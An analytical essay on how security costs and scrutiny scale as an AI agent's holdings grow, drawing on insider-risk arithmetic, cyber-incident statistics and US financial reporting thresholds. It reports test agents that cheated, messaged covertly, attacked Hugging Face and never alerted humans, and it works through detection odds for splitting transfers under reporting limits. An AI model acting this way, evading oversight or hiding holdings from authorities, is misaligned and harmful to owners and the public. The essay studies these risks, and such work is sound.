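If 1,000 employees each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of betraying their employer, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, using the same formula as for breaches of separate parts.

Suppose 1,000 identical copies share a single disposition, which has a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. There is a 99.9 percent chance that none of them will betray the owner and a 0.1 percent chance that all of them will.

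The average number of traitors is one in both cases, so the benefit of copies depends on how much each insider can reach. If $1 billion is divided equally and each insider can take only $1 million, the expected loss is $1 million with either workforce. If any insider can take everything, the expected loss is about $632 million with the employees but still $1 million with the copies. Copies therefore help most where one traitor can ruin the owner.

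Human employers reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve anything important. The table shows the chance of losing everything under several arrangements, assuming that any traitor, or any fixed pair of traitors, can take all the holdings.

| Workforce | 1,000 workers | 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees acting alone | 63 percent | More than 99.99 percent |
| Employees in fixed pairs, where both must betray | 0.05 percent | 0.5 percent |
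| Identical copies | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Copies that also have a 0.01 percent chance each of turning bad independently | 9.6 percent | 63 percent |

With 1,000 workers, paired employees are safer than identical copies, which gain nothing from pairing because they would betray together. With 10,000 workers, the copies are safer because their risk does not rise with their number. The result for employees assumes the pairs stay fixed. If any two traitors among 1,000 employees could find each other and act together, the risk would be 26 percent.

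In the last row, each copy is only a tenth as likely as an employee to turn bad on its own, but 10,000 copies are as risky as 1,000 employees, so even a small chance of independent change can remove the advantage. For 1,000 copies to add no more than another 0.1 percent to the risk, that chance has to be at most about one in a million per copy. Pairing reduces the risk from independent change, because both copies in a pair are very unlikely to change independently, but it leaves the 0.1 percent risk from their shared disposition.

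All these percentages are assumptions. An employer can estimate the chance of betrayal from the records of many past employees, but an owner of 1,000 copies has in effect hired one individual 1,000 times and can't estimate it that way. If the tests missed a bad disposition, the owner might not discover it until the copies had taken everything.

### Creating an agent stronger than oneself

An AI might respond to this danger by refusing to create powerful subordinates. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in an economy where the strong can take everything the weak own. The AI would need more power to take resources from others. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power at the fastest rate requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

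The paperclip AI faces the same problem with its specialist that humans face with the paperclip AI. It loses control if the specialist has different interests, is stronger than the paperclip AI, and wants more resources than the paperclip AI and everyone weaker hold together. A specialist in gaining power would meet all three conditions and take the paperclip AI's resources, leaving it with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip AI therefore never switches that specialist on. It can safely use research specialists because they cannot seize anything.

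Writing the specialist's goal more carefully may not solve the problem. The paperclip AI could tell it to gather a certain amount of power, hand it all over and switch itself off. But Gans argued that the specialist could never be sure its work was finished, so it would keep running and accumulating power as long as it saw some chance that more would be needed.

A simple calculation shows how this caution would depend on size. Suppose an AI holds H dollars, and a new subordinate would add G dollars if loyal but take everything if disloyal. Employing it pays on average only if the chance of disloyalty is below

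G / (H + G)

For a subordinate that would add $10 million, the highest acceptable chance of betrayal is 50 percent for an AI that holds $10 million and about 1 percent for one that holds $1 billion. The richer AI has far more to lose for the same gain, so it needs much stronger evidence of loyalty or has to restrict what the subordinate can access.

Gans acknowledged that the result fails if an AI can improve itself and remain bound to its original goals, because it then needs no separate specialist. Exact copies may also avoid the problem, since they need not have different interests, but this depends on how their goal is worded. Copies that all want more paperclips to exist have no reason to rob one another, but they would if each wanted more paperclips in its own warehouse.

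### How copies come to differ

Copies of a model start with the same dispositions but receive different instructions, read different documents and work on different tasks. Hanson expected brain emulations to adapt to their work in ways that would make them hard to merge back into a single mind. An owner that kept replacing specialists with fresh copies of one generalist would get more uniform values but worse work.

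Shulman's remedy of running each copy only briefly also makes a shift in values less likely only if the hourly risk rises as a copy runs. For example, if the chance of a shift grows with the square of running time, replacing one 100-hour run with ten 10-hour runs cuts the total risk to a tenth. If the hourly risk is constant, restarting doesn't change the chance of a shift, though it does limit how long a changed copy can act. Each new copy must also take time to learn what the last one knew, and any notes it reads may pass on whatever changed its predecessor.

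Too little variety among agents causes different problems. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests across two services. To complete all eight available jobs, a group needed at least six agents to choose the first service and at least two to choose the second. If the agents chose independently, all with the same ideal probability, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average. Several models did better when each agent in a group received a different number than when all nine received the same one. For two of these models, the overall share of requests to each service was nearly the same either way, so the improvement came from giving agents in the same group different inputs.

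Different experiences may not be enough to make copies act differently. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) tested how drivers respond to a forecast of what other drivers will do. Agents running the same model tended to react the same way even when their histories differed. In one mixed group, travel time averaged 80 minutes for agents and 44 for people. An owner's copies could therefore be too similar to divide work well but still different enough for some to become disloyal.

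### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident is the best evidence so far on how large numbers of copies behave when they can act together. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

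OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Many tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and some agents began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could create folders in a shared service for downloading software, and that other agents could read the folder names. It asked for help in a folder name. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored.

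About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed much of the solidarity that Shulman predicted. Agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. One coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents that were running out of budget and persuade them to take such risks. But the agents, which often called themselves a "collective", were loyal to each other, so their solidarity gave OpenAI no protection.

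More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part in it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely. They found three to six that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

A conspiracy of 700 people would be very hard to keep secret. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the others, the chance that at least one would is 99.9 percent. A large human workforce therefore provides some of its own surveillance, which becomes more effective as a plot needs more people. Copies of one model provide much less if they all reason alike about whether to report.

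The agents were also far more trusting than the AI in Gans's model. The one that started the message board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. Another found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. These agents may have had little to lose by sharing, since they owned nothing and many believed they had already failed.

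Shared aims didn't remove the need for internal security either, since an agent that fully trusts another's motives still has to know which messages come from it. Agents overwrote one another's work and invented rules for holding or vetoing actions. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

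Restarting did not work as Shulman had hoped. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving notes for one another in May. On 6 July the company switched to a new copy of the download service, which erased the old messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI notes that the research model's training had overlapped with the earlier message board, so the new agents may have learned to look for one. Deleting copies gives a fresh start only if the owner also controls what carries over through training, shared files and notes.

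OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

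Investigating the attack was also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, roughly $300 per transcript. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. An owner that uses copies of an AI to investigate other copies may spend less on staff, but the investigation may no longer be independent.

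None of this shows how often betrayal happens in ordinary work. The research model was not intended for release, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure hacking ability, and impossible tasks gave the agents an unusual reason to cheat. One OpenAI researcher also said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

Agents that mean well can still leave overall safety to one another, as the teams writing sepsis software did. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s. On average across the five models, teams scored 24 percentage points lower for safety than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of this gap to teams being less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. After they adjusted for these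 three steps, the gap was 4 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another and having the manager review everything. None of these closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system did not close it either. Putting a single agent in charge of safety helped, but that agent had authority to change any file, which would also make it an owner's most dangerous insider.

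The harm from poor teamwork is hard to predict. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task, but the smallest, at 3 points, when the same researchers asked for a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. An owner therefore can't assume that a team tested on one job will be as safe on another.

### Coordination costs in larger teams

Copies of the same model can also have conflicting aims if they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. The team achieved 30 percent, or 7 percent when its agents could not send messages.

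A larger share of agents stayed idle in larger teams. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet 5, the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline.

The GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with their teammates, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Trials with interference usually produced better results overall, so an owner who wants the most valuable work done might tolerate it, even though it would look much like an insider attack to the user whose job was stopped or shrunk.

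Communication is a large part of the cost. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages took about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Running every arrangement took 5.4 billion, so the teams with messaging used more than all the others together.

Coordination work can grow much faster than the number of agents if every agent tries to read everything. If all 1,200 agents on the OpenAI message board had read all 70,000 messages and files, they would have processed 84 million items in total. With ten times as many agents, each posting as often as before, the total would be 100 times higher. The agents began to solve this by setting up separate mailboxes, which keep the amount of reading roughly proportional to the number of agents if each one corresponds with only a few others.

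But sending a message to the right agent does not ensure that the agent acts on it. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents placed a shared order or booking in which one user had made a special request. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request at least 94 percent of the time, but often acted before the message reached its working memory. When the researchers reran failed trials with Opus 5, 45.5 percent succeeded without any change. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 percent. A similar check before each payment would be easy to add, but it would slow every payment.

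Errors can also build up as work passes from one agent to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google-led study from December 2025 by Yubin Kim and colleagues, tested 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks, according to Paliskara and colleagues. If each of ten agents has a 2 percent chance of introducing an error and passes its work on unchecked, the chance of at least one error in the result is 18 percent. If a central agent catches three quarters of the errors at each step, the chance falls to 5 percent, but the owner has to pay for ten extra checks.

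A central agent also helped in the shared-budget test. With a team lead instructed to put the most valuable work first, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, but the largest teams did not.

Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues tested human teams, so their results do not show that copies coordinate worse than employees would. An AI can also give the whole job to one agent, an option a human employer rarely has. That avoids most of the coordination cost if one agent can handle the work in the time available. But that agent then needs access to everything, so a single planted instruction could be enough to lose it all.

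## What do the records of real organisations show?

Governments, insurers and researchers have recorded cyber attacks on firms of every size. These records come closer than any others to measuring how security costs grow with size. Larger firms suffer more attacks, but the number of attacks grows more slowly than firm size. Spending and losses grow roughly in proportion to size, and the data are too rough to show whether the cost elasticity is slightly above or below 1.

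### How often attackers reach small and large firms

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked 2,112 businesses whether they had noticed any breach or attack in the previous 12 months, including failed attempts. It also counted cyber crimes, a narrower category based on legal definitions. The average workforces in the table come from figures compiled by the website Merchant Savvy.

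| Size of business | Average workforce | Reported any breach or attack | Reported a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 workers) | 4 | 42 percent | 17 percent |
| Small (10 to 49) | 20 | 46 percent | 24 percent |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 97 | 65 percent | 41 percent |
| Large (250 or more) | 1,350 | 69 percent | 48 percent |

The average large business has about 370 times as many workers as the average micro business, but is only 1.6 times as likely to report a breach or attack. That gives an elasticity of about 0.08, compared with 0.18 for cyber crime. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the elasticity is about 0.3, because 7 percent of large businesses reported an attack compared with 1 percent of micro businesses. Size therefore seems to matter more for serious attacks than for phishing emails, which criminals can send to everyone. The ransomware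 estimate is rough because the 7 percent represents only about 11 firms. The survey reached 155 of the 8,335 large businesses counted in the UK government's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025).

Each business also counts only once in these percentages, however many attacks it faced. One large business told the researchers that it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week, but it counts the same as a large business that noticed a single attempt. The number of attacks probably rises faster with business size than the percentages do.

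The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) extends the comparison to much larger firms, using a database of more than 150,000 incidents that became public. Relative to their numbers, firms with more than $100 billion in annual revenue appear in the recent data 620 times as often as the average firm. Firms with less than $10 million appear about half as often as the average.

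Incidents per firm rise more slowly than revenue, so the elasticity is below 1. Firms with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion have about 100 times the revenue of those with $100 million to $1 billion, but about 11 times as many incidents per firm, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5. When the data began, around 2009, the larger firms had 31 times as many incidents per firm, for an elasticity of 0.75.

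A second estimate from the same study gives a much smaller gap. The estimated yearly chance of at least one incident is 3.1 times as high for the $10 billion to $100 billion group as for the $100 million to $1 billion group, which is an elasticity of about 0.25. One reason is that a firm with several incidents in a year counts once. Another is that this estimate leaves out firms that never appear in the incident database, and most of those are probably small.

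The gap has narrowed because risk has risen for smaller firms and fallen for the very largest. Since 2008, the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms below $1 billion in revenue. For corporations above $100 billion, it has fallen by half according to the study's summary, or by a third according to its main text. Cyentia's data do not show why, but the institute suggests that criminals may have turned to easier targets, or that large firms' security budgets have kept up with new threats better than small firms' budgets.

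### Are medium-sized firms the most exposed?

Some researchers think that the risk of attack peaks in the middle of the size range. Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, model an economy in which attackers choose what size of firm to target and firms choose how many security staff to employ. An attacker pays a fixed cost to search for a target. On finding one, the attacker decides how hard to attack, up to a limit. If the attack has strength a and the firm's defence has strength c, the attack succeeds with probability

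1 / (1 + e^(c − a))

When the attack and the defence are equally strong, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 27 percent if the defence is one unit stronger, and to 12 percent if it is two units stronger. While a successful attack lasts, the attacker takes 27.5 percent of the firm's output.

Suppose that a search costs $20,000. A firm with a yearly output of $50,000 is safe, because an attacker could gain at most $13,750. A firm with an output of $1 million and a 50 percent chance of being breached offers an average gain of $137,500. A firm with an output of $100 million would have to hold the attacker's chance of success to 0.5 percent to be no more attractive. In the model, the largest firms defend themselves well enough to deter many attackers, so medium-sized firms are the most frequent victims.

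Baksy and Caratelli chose their model's parameters to match the number of security staff at firms of each size, so the model's agreement with those figures does not test it. The risk of attack at each size is a better test, because they did not use it to fit the model. In the model, this risk peaks among medium-sized firms, as it does in data from Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases. In another database, the share of reported American incidents at firms with 101 to 1,000 workers rose from about 16 percent in 2010 to nearly 36 percent in 2022, although a rising share does not show that these firms face the highest risk.

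Security ratings also dip between the smallest firms and the largest. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, published by the US Office of Financial Research in September 2025, analyses the ratings firm CyberCube's scores for thousands of companies. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector. Security scores are fairly high for very small firms, lowest for firms with revenue of $1 million to $10 million, and highest for the largest. The scores come from a model, not observed attacks, and combine a firm's defences with its chance of becoming a target, so a tiny firm can score well simply because it has little worth stealing.

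The two studies also disagree about which size of firm is most vulnerable. One puts the peak at revenue of $1 million to $10 million, which typically means a few dozen workers at most, while Baksy and Caratelli find it among firms several times larger. Neither the UK survey nor Cyentia's data show any fall in risk among the largest firms. The survey can't rule one out, because it puts a firm with 300 workers in the same group as one with 30,000. Cyentia's data separate the largest corporations and still show more incidents per firm at each step up in revenue, but large corporations' incidents are also more likely to become public.

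Baksy and Caratelli's model suggests that better attack technology could help or hurt large firms, depending on what improves. When the researchers raised the maximum strength of an attack fivefold, attackers concentrated on large firms, whose share of the economy's output fell. The share of all firms successfully attacked rose by only about 13 percent. When they instead made it five times easier for attackers to find targets, the share of firms successfully attacked rose almost eightfold. Small and medium-sized firms suffered most, and output shifted towards the largest. Cheap automated searches for flaws, like those that AI agents ran on smart contracts, are more like the second change.

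### What firms spend on protection

Surveys of security budgets usually include few small firms, so Baksy and Caratelli instead counted security staff, using LinkedIn profiles of nearly 90 million workers a year at nearly 8 million firms. The share of workers in security jobs rises with firm size, to 0.46 percent in the largest firms.

The paper's text overstates how steeply the security share rises with firm size. It reports that the share is almost a percentage point higher in a firm twice as large, which is impossible if the share is below half a percent even in the largest firms. The estimates make sense if the share is measured in percent, in which case doubling a firm's size adds about 0.01 of a percentage point.

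Even a small increase in the share of staff who work in security means that security staff are growing faster than the workforce. The most relevant estimate comes from tracking the same firms over time, because an AI agent adding to its holdings is also a single holder that grows. It implies that when a firm's workforce grows by 1 percent, its security staff grow by about 1.17 percent if they make up 0.1 percent of the workforce, and by about 1.04 percent if they make up 0.46 percent.

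Spending shows a different pattern. The table uses totals from Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024), in Canadian dollars, divided by the number of firms in each group. The last column assumes that Canadian firms employ as many people on average as British firms in the same size group.

| Workers | Prevention and detection per firm | Recovery from incidents per firm | Total per worker |
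|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | $15,300 | $1,800 | $870 |
| 50 to 249 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $1,340 |
| 250 or more | $960,000 | $100,000 | $790 |

The total grows faster than the workforce between the small and medium groups, with an elasticity of about 1.3, and more slowly between the medium and large groups, with an elasticity of about 0.8. From small to large the elasticity is 0.98, so the total grows almost in proportion to the workforce. This overall elasticity depends on the borrowed workforce figures, and would be 1.05 if large Canadian firms averaged 1,000 workers instead of 1,350.

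Large firms therefore employ relatively more security staff than medium-sized firms but seem to spend less per worker. Much of this is because smaller firms buy protection from outside. A firm with 0.46 percent of its staff in security has one specialist for every 217 workers. A firm with 50 workers that hired one specialist would have 2 percent of its staff in security, more than four times the share in the largest firms. Such a firm does better to pay a contractor for a few hours a week, and the contractor's staff appear in LinkedIn data as the contractor's employees.

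The Canadian figures support this explanation. Half of the businesses had no security employees, and the most common reason, given by 47 percent, was that they used consultants or contractors. Salaries made up only $3.8 billion of the $11 billion that firms spent on prevention and detection, and most of the rest went on software, contractors and other purchases. In the UK, 44 percent of micro businesses used an outside security provider. Staff counts therefore miss a large part of small firms' protection, and the elasticity of staff counts is probably higher than that of total spending.

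The peak in spending per worker among medium-sized firms may reflect the fixed costs of a first security team. A firm with 20 workers can do without one, and a firm with 1,000 can spread the cost over more workers. The averages for small firms also include many that bought no protection, since only 56 percent of the Canadian businesses reported any spending on it. Small firms' low spending is a diseconomy of scale only if they are as well protected as larger firms, and the survey doesn't show that they are.

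### What attacks cost firms of different sizes

Early estimates of the cost of an incident varied widely. According to Anderson's *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*, Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND analysed more than 12,000 incidents from 2005 to 2015 in 2016 and put the cost to the average firm at about $200,000. The Ponemon Institute's estimate for a data breach was $4 million. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) noted that the costs were generally lower than firms' losses from fraud, theft, corruption or bad debt.

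Costs have since risen steeply. In Cyentia's data, the median loss grew from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. As a share of the victim's yearly revenue, the median rose from 0.08 to 0.65 percent. In the worst 5 percent of incidents, the loss exceeded a year's revenue.

Larger firms lose more per incident, but a smaller share of their revenue. For firms with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion, the median loss is $467,000, and 5 percent of losses exceed $12.3 million. For firms with revenue above $10 billion, the median is $2.2 million, and 5 percent exceed $266 million. If the second group has about 100 times the revenue of the first, the elasticity of losses with respect to revenue is 0.34 for a typical loss and 0.67 for an extreme one.

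A firm's expected loss is the number of incidents multiplied by the average loss in each, so the two elasticities add. Combining 0.5 for the number of incidents with 0.34 for a typical loss gives about 0.85. Using the elasticity for extreme losses instead gives about 1.2. The extreme losses deserve more weight because a few of them make up much of the total. With the lower estimate for the number of incidents, 0.25, the range falls to about 0.6 to 0.9.

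Insurers can measure expected losses more directly because they know how many customers made no claim. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* gives these figures for American customers in 2025. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Yearly revenue | Claims per 100 policies | Average cost per claim | Average cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1.39 | $142,000 | $2,000 |
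| $100 million to $999 million | 5.22 | $759,000 | $40,000 |
| $1 billion or more | 9.95 | $4.43 million | $441,000 |

If the average revenues in the three groups are $10 million, $300 million and $3 billion, the elasticity of the cost per policy is 0.88 between the first two groups and 1.05 between the last two. If the largest customers average $10 billion instead, the second figure falls to 0.69. Insurance claims also leave out some losses, because customers usually bear small losses themselves and the policy's limit cuts off the largest ones, which probably hides more of large firms' losses.

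The results also vary from year to year. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the average claim by a large American firm nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. With the same assumed revenues, the elasticity from the smallest group to the largest was 0.85 in 2024 and 0.95 in 2025. The cybercrime costs reported to the Australian authorities fluctuate even more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25 factsheet for businesses and organisations* (2025) gives an average of 202,700 Australian dollars for large businesses, up 219 percent in a year, and 56,600 for small ones. If the large businesses are about 100 times bigger, the elasticity of the cost per report rose from about 0.05 to 0.28.

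The insurer Coalition (2026), which has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, found a smaller gap. Customers with more than $100 million in revenue made claims five times as often as smaller ones and lost an average of $268,000 per claim, compared with $116,000 across all customers. Their expected loss is therefore at least 12 times as high. The smaller group includes businesses of every size below $100 million, so the larger customers' revenue is probably much more than 12 times as high, which would put the elasticity below 1.

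Some of the growth in losses has more to do with lawsuits than with theft. Chubb attributes the rise in large American claims partly to lawsuits over privacy and data breaches, and partly to business interruptions. In Europe and the UK, where such lawsuits are rare, large firms made 1.75 claims per 100 policies in 2025, only slightly more than the 1.58 for small firms. But lawsuits do not easily explain the gap in Australia and New Zealand, where Chubb considers the legal environment relatively benign and large firms still made almost 50 times as many claims per policy as small ones.

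### Incidents that nobody records

Small firms may report fewer attacks because they notice fewer, and the UK researchers warn that smaller organisations may have less sophisticated monitoring. If micro businesses are only 61 percent as likely as large ones to notice the same attack, that would explain the whole difference between them in reported breaches and attacks. To explain the whole difference in cyber crime, they would have to be only 35 percent as likely to notice it. The 61 percent figure is easy to believe, but 35 percent is harder to accept because a successful crime usually leaves some trace.

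Disclosure distorts Cyentia's figures in the same direction, because reporting rules often apply mainly to large or publicly traded firms. If an incident at a firm with 100 times the revenue is twice as likely to become public, the true elasticity for the number of incidents is about 0.36 instead of 0.5. Reports to the police vary less with firm size. In Canada, 16 percent of the large businesses affected by an incident told the police, compared with 12 percent of the small ones.

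Missing incidents bias the cost per incident the other way. Among British micro and small businesses whose most disruptive attack had some harmful outcome, the median cost was £560. In Cyentia's data, the median loss for firms with less than $100 million in revenue is $357,000. The British figure includes minor incidents, while Cyentia's comes from public records, which seldom include a small firm's loss unless it is unusually large. Recorded losses are therefore too high for small firms, which makes the estimated elasticity of losses too low.

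Combining the number of incidents with the cost per incident partly cancels out these two biases. The insurers' data avoid some of the problem because a customer with a loss has a reason to report it. News coverage makes the problem worse. For 2024, the median loss is $950,000 in Cyentia's database and $28.5 million in a set of incidents gathered from news and other online sources.

Baksy and Caratelli suspect that medium-sized firms underreport attacks the most. Disclosure rules apply mainly to larger and listed companies. In a 2016 Ponemon Institute survey, 55 percent of firms with 100 to 1,000 employees reported an attack in the previous year, far more than databases of known incidents suggest. If they are right, the true risk rises faster from small to medium-sized firms than the records show, and more slowly from medium-sized to large ones.

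### Revenue and headcount are not holdings

Even perfect data on firms' annual revenue and headcount would measure the wrong kind of size for an AI agent, which has to protect a stock of money, compute and infrastructure. Suppose an investment fund's security costs grow in proportion to its staff, and a fund with 100 times as much money needs ten times as many staff. The elasticity is then 1 with respect to headcount but only 0.5 with respect to money. The difference would be even larger for an AI that managed more money without adding agents or accounts, but would disappear for one that added an agent for every extra $1 million.

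Most attacks on firms also don't take what the firm owns. Among British businesses that noticed a breach or attack, 3 percent had money stolen, while 8 percent temporarily lost access to files or networks. Thieves can't steal a factory or customers' loyalty, so a firm's losses can grow more slowly than its wealth. An AI that holds mostly transferable money has more to lose in a single theft. If it had no customers, though, it would also avoid the privacy lawsuits that inflate the claims of large American firms.

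Firms can get some stolen money back. Coalition recovered $21.8 million for its policyholders in 2025, an average of $202,000 per successful case. Recorded losses are already lower because of such help, which an AI hiding its holdings from the authorities could not count on.

Most large firms have also had years to build their defences. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, a firm chooses its protection one period before it learns how large it will be, so a firm that grows unexpectedly faces attackers with defences meant for a smaller firm. An AI's holdings could grow much faster than a firm's usually do. If they grew tenfold before it had time to add protection, its losses could rise faster than we would expect from the records of established firms of either size.

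## At what sizes do money and compute trigger official scrutiny?

Many official duties begin only when holdings or transactions reach a set size, called a scrutiny threshold. In the United States, the thresholds for money run from $3,000 for a single transfer to $700 billion for a bank. The main thresholds for compute are based on the number of operations used to train a model, so an AI can control many chips without crossing one. A single threshold makes cost jump at one size, then matters less as holdings grow. The overall cost elasticity depends on how many thresholds an owner reaches and how much each one adds.

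### The cost of crossing a line

Suppose an owner's assets earn 1 percent a year after all other costs, and rules that cost $50 million a year apply once assets reach $100 billion. Crossing that line cuts the owner's annual earnings from almost $1 billion to about $950 million, and the owner needs another $5 billion of assets to make up the difference. An owner that could grow only to $103 billion therefore earns more by stopping just short of $100 billion, while one that could grow to $120 billion earns more by continuing.

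In general, an owner who crosses a threshold breaks even once its holdings exceed the threshold by C / r, where C is the yearly cost of the rules and r is the net return on each dollar. At a return of 5 percent, the owner in the example needs to be only $1 billion above the threshold to break even. A threshold is therefore a bigger obstacle to a bank, which earns little on each dollar, than to an AI with very profitable uses for money.

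The table compares two owners. The first owner's costs rise once, by $50 million, when its holdings reach $100 billion. The second owner's costs rise each time its holdings grow tenfold, by 0.05 percent of the threshold crossed.

| Holdings | Yearly cost, single step | Share of holdings | Yearly cost, repeated steps | Share of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | None | $5 million | 0.05 percent |
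| $100 billion | $50 million | 0.05 percent | $55 million | 0.055 percent |
| $1 trillion | $50 million | 0.005 percent | $555 million | 0.056 percent |
| $10 trillion | $50 million | 0.0005 percent | $5.6 billion | 0.056 percent |

Cost elasticity is zero at every size above the threshold if there is only one step. With repeated steps, it is about 1 over any range that includes several of them, although the cost per dollar varies a lot between one threshold and the next. For example, an owner with $99 billion pays only the $5 million step, or 0.005 percent of its holdings. If each step cost 20 times as much as the last instead of ten times, the elasticity would be about 1.3.

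Fixed dollar thresholds also catch owners whose holdings have grown only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 4 percent a year including inflation, a bank that keeps pace goes from $75 billion to $100 billion in just over seven years. Michelle Bowman, who heads bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in December 2026 that some thresholds had not changed in four decades. The Fed is drafting a proposal to adjust its own thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

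### Reports on payments and investments

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must also report suspicious activity above $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the case, and at any size if they suspect an insider. Those were the rules in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the Treasury might raise both kinds of threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

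Some thresholds are lower in particular places. Until March 2027, businesses such as money transmitters and currency exchanges in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. The order is meant to expose the finances of drug cartels, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

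An AI agent seldom handles banknotes, so the $3,000 threshold for transfers matters more to it. Financial institutions have to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass on details that identify the sender. In November 2026, US officials withdrew a plan to lower the threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). The plan would also have applied these requirements to cryptocurrency (Keely, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, 2026).

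Under US law, an owner who splits transactions to avoid these reports commits a crime, even if the money is legal. For example, it is illegal to deposit $45,000 in cash as five payments of $9,000 for this purpose, whereas a single deposit would only lead the bank to file a routine form.

Splitting also gets riskier as the sum grows. Moving $1 million in transfers of less than $3,000 takes at least 334 transfers, and moving $10 million takes 3,334. Suppose each transfer has a one in 10,000 chance of attracting an investigator, who then finds and freezes everything. The chance of losing the money is about 3.3 percent for $1 million and 28 percent for $10 million. A tenfold increase in the sum therefore raises the expected loss 86-fold, from about $33,000 to $2.8 million.

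Under the Securities Exchange Act, investment managers who control at least $100 million of US-listed shares must publish their positions every quarter. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must also disclose the stake. Because this second threshold depends on the company's size, it covers a $10 million stake in a company worth $150 million but not a $10 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion. These reports cost little to file, but they show rivals what the investor holds.

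In August 2026, the United States permanently ended the requirement for American companies to tell FinCEN who ultimately owns or controls them, and it plans to delete what they had already reported, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that several states have sued to restore the requirement and asked the court to halt the deletion. For now, officials have one fewer way to trace the owner of a company through which an AI holds money.

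### Thresholds for banks and stablecoin issuers

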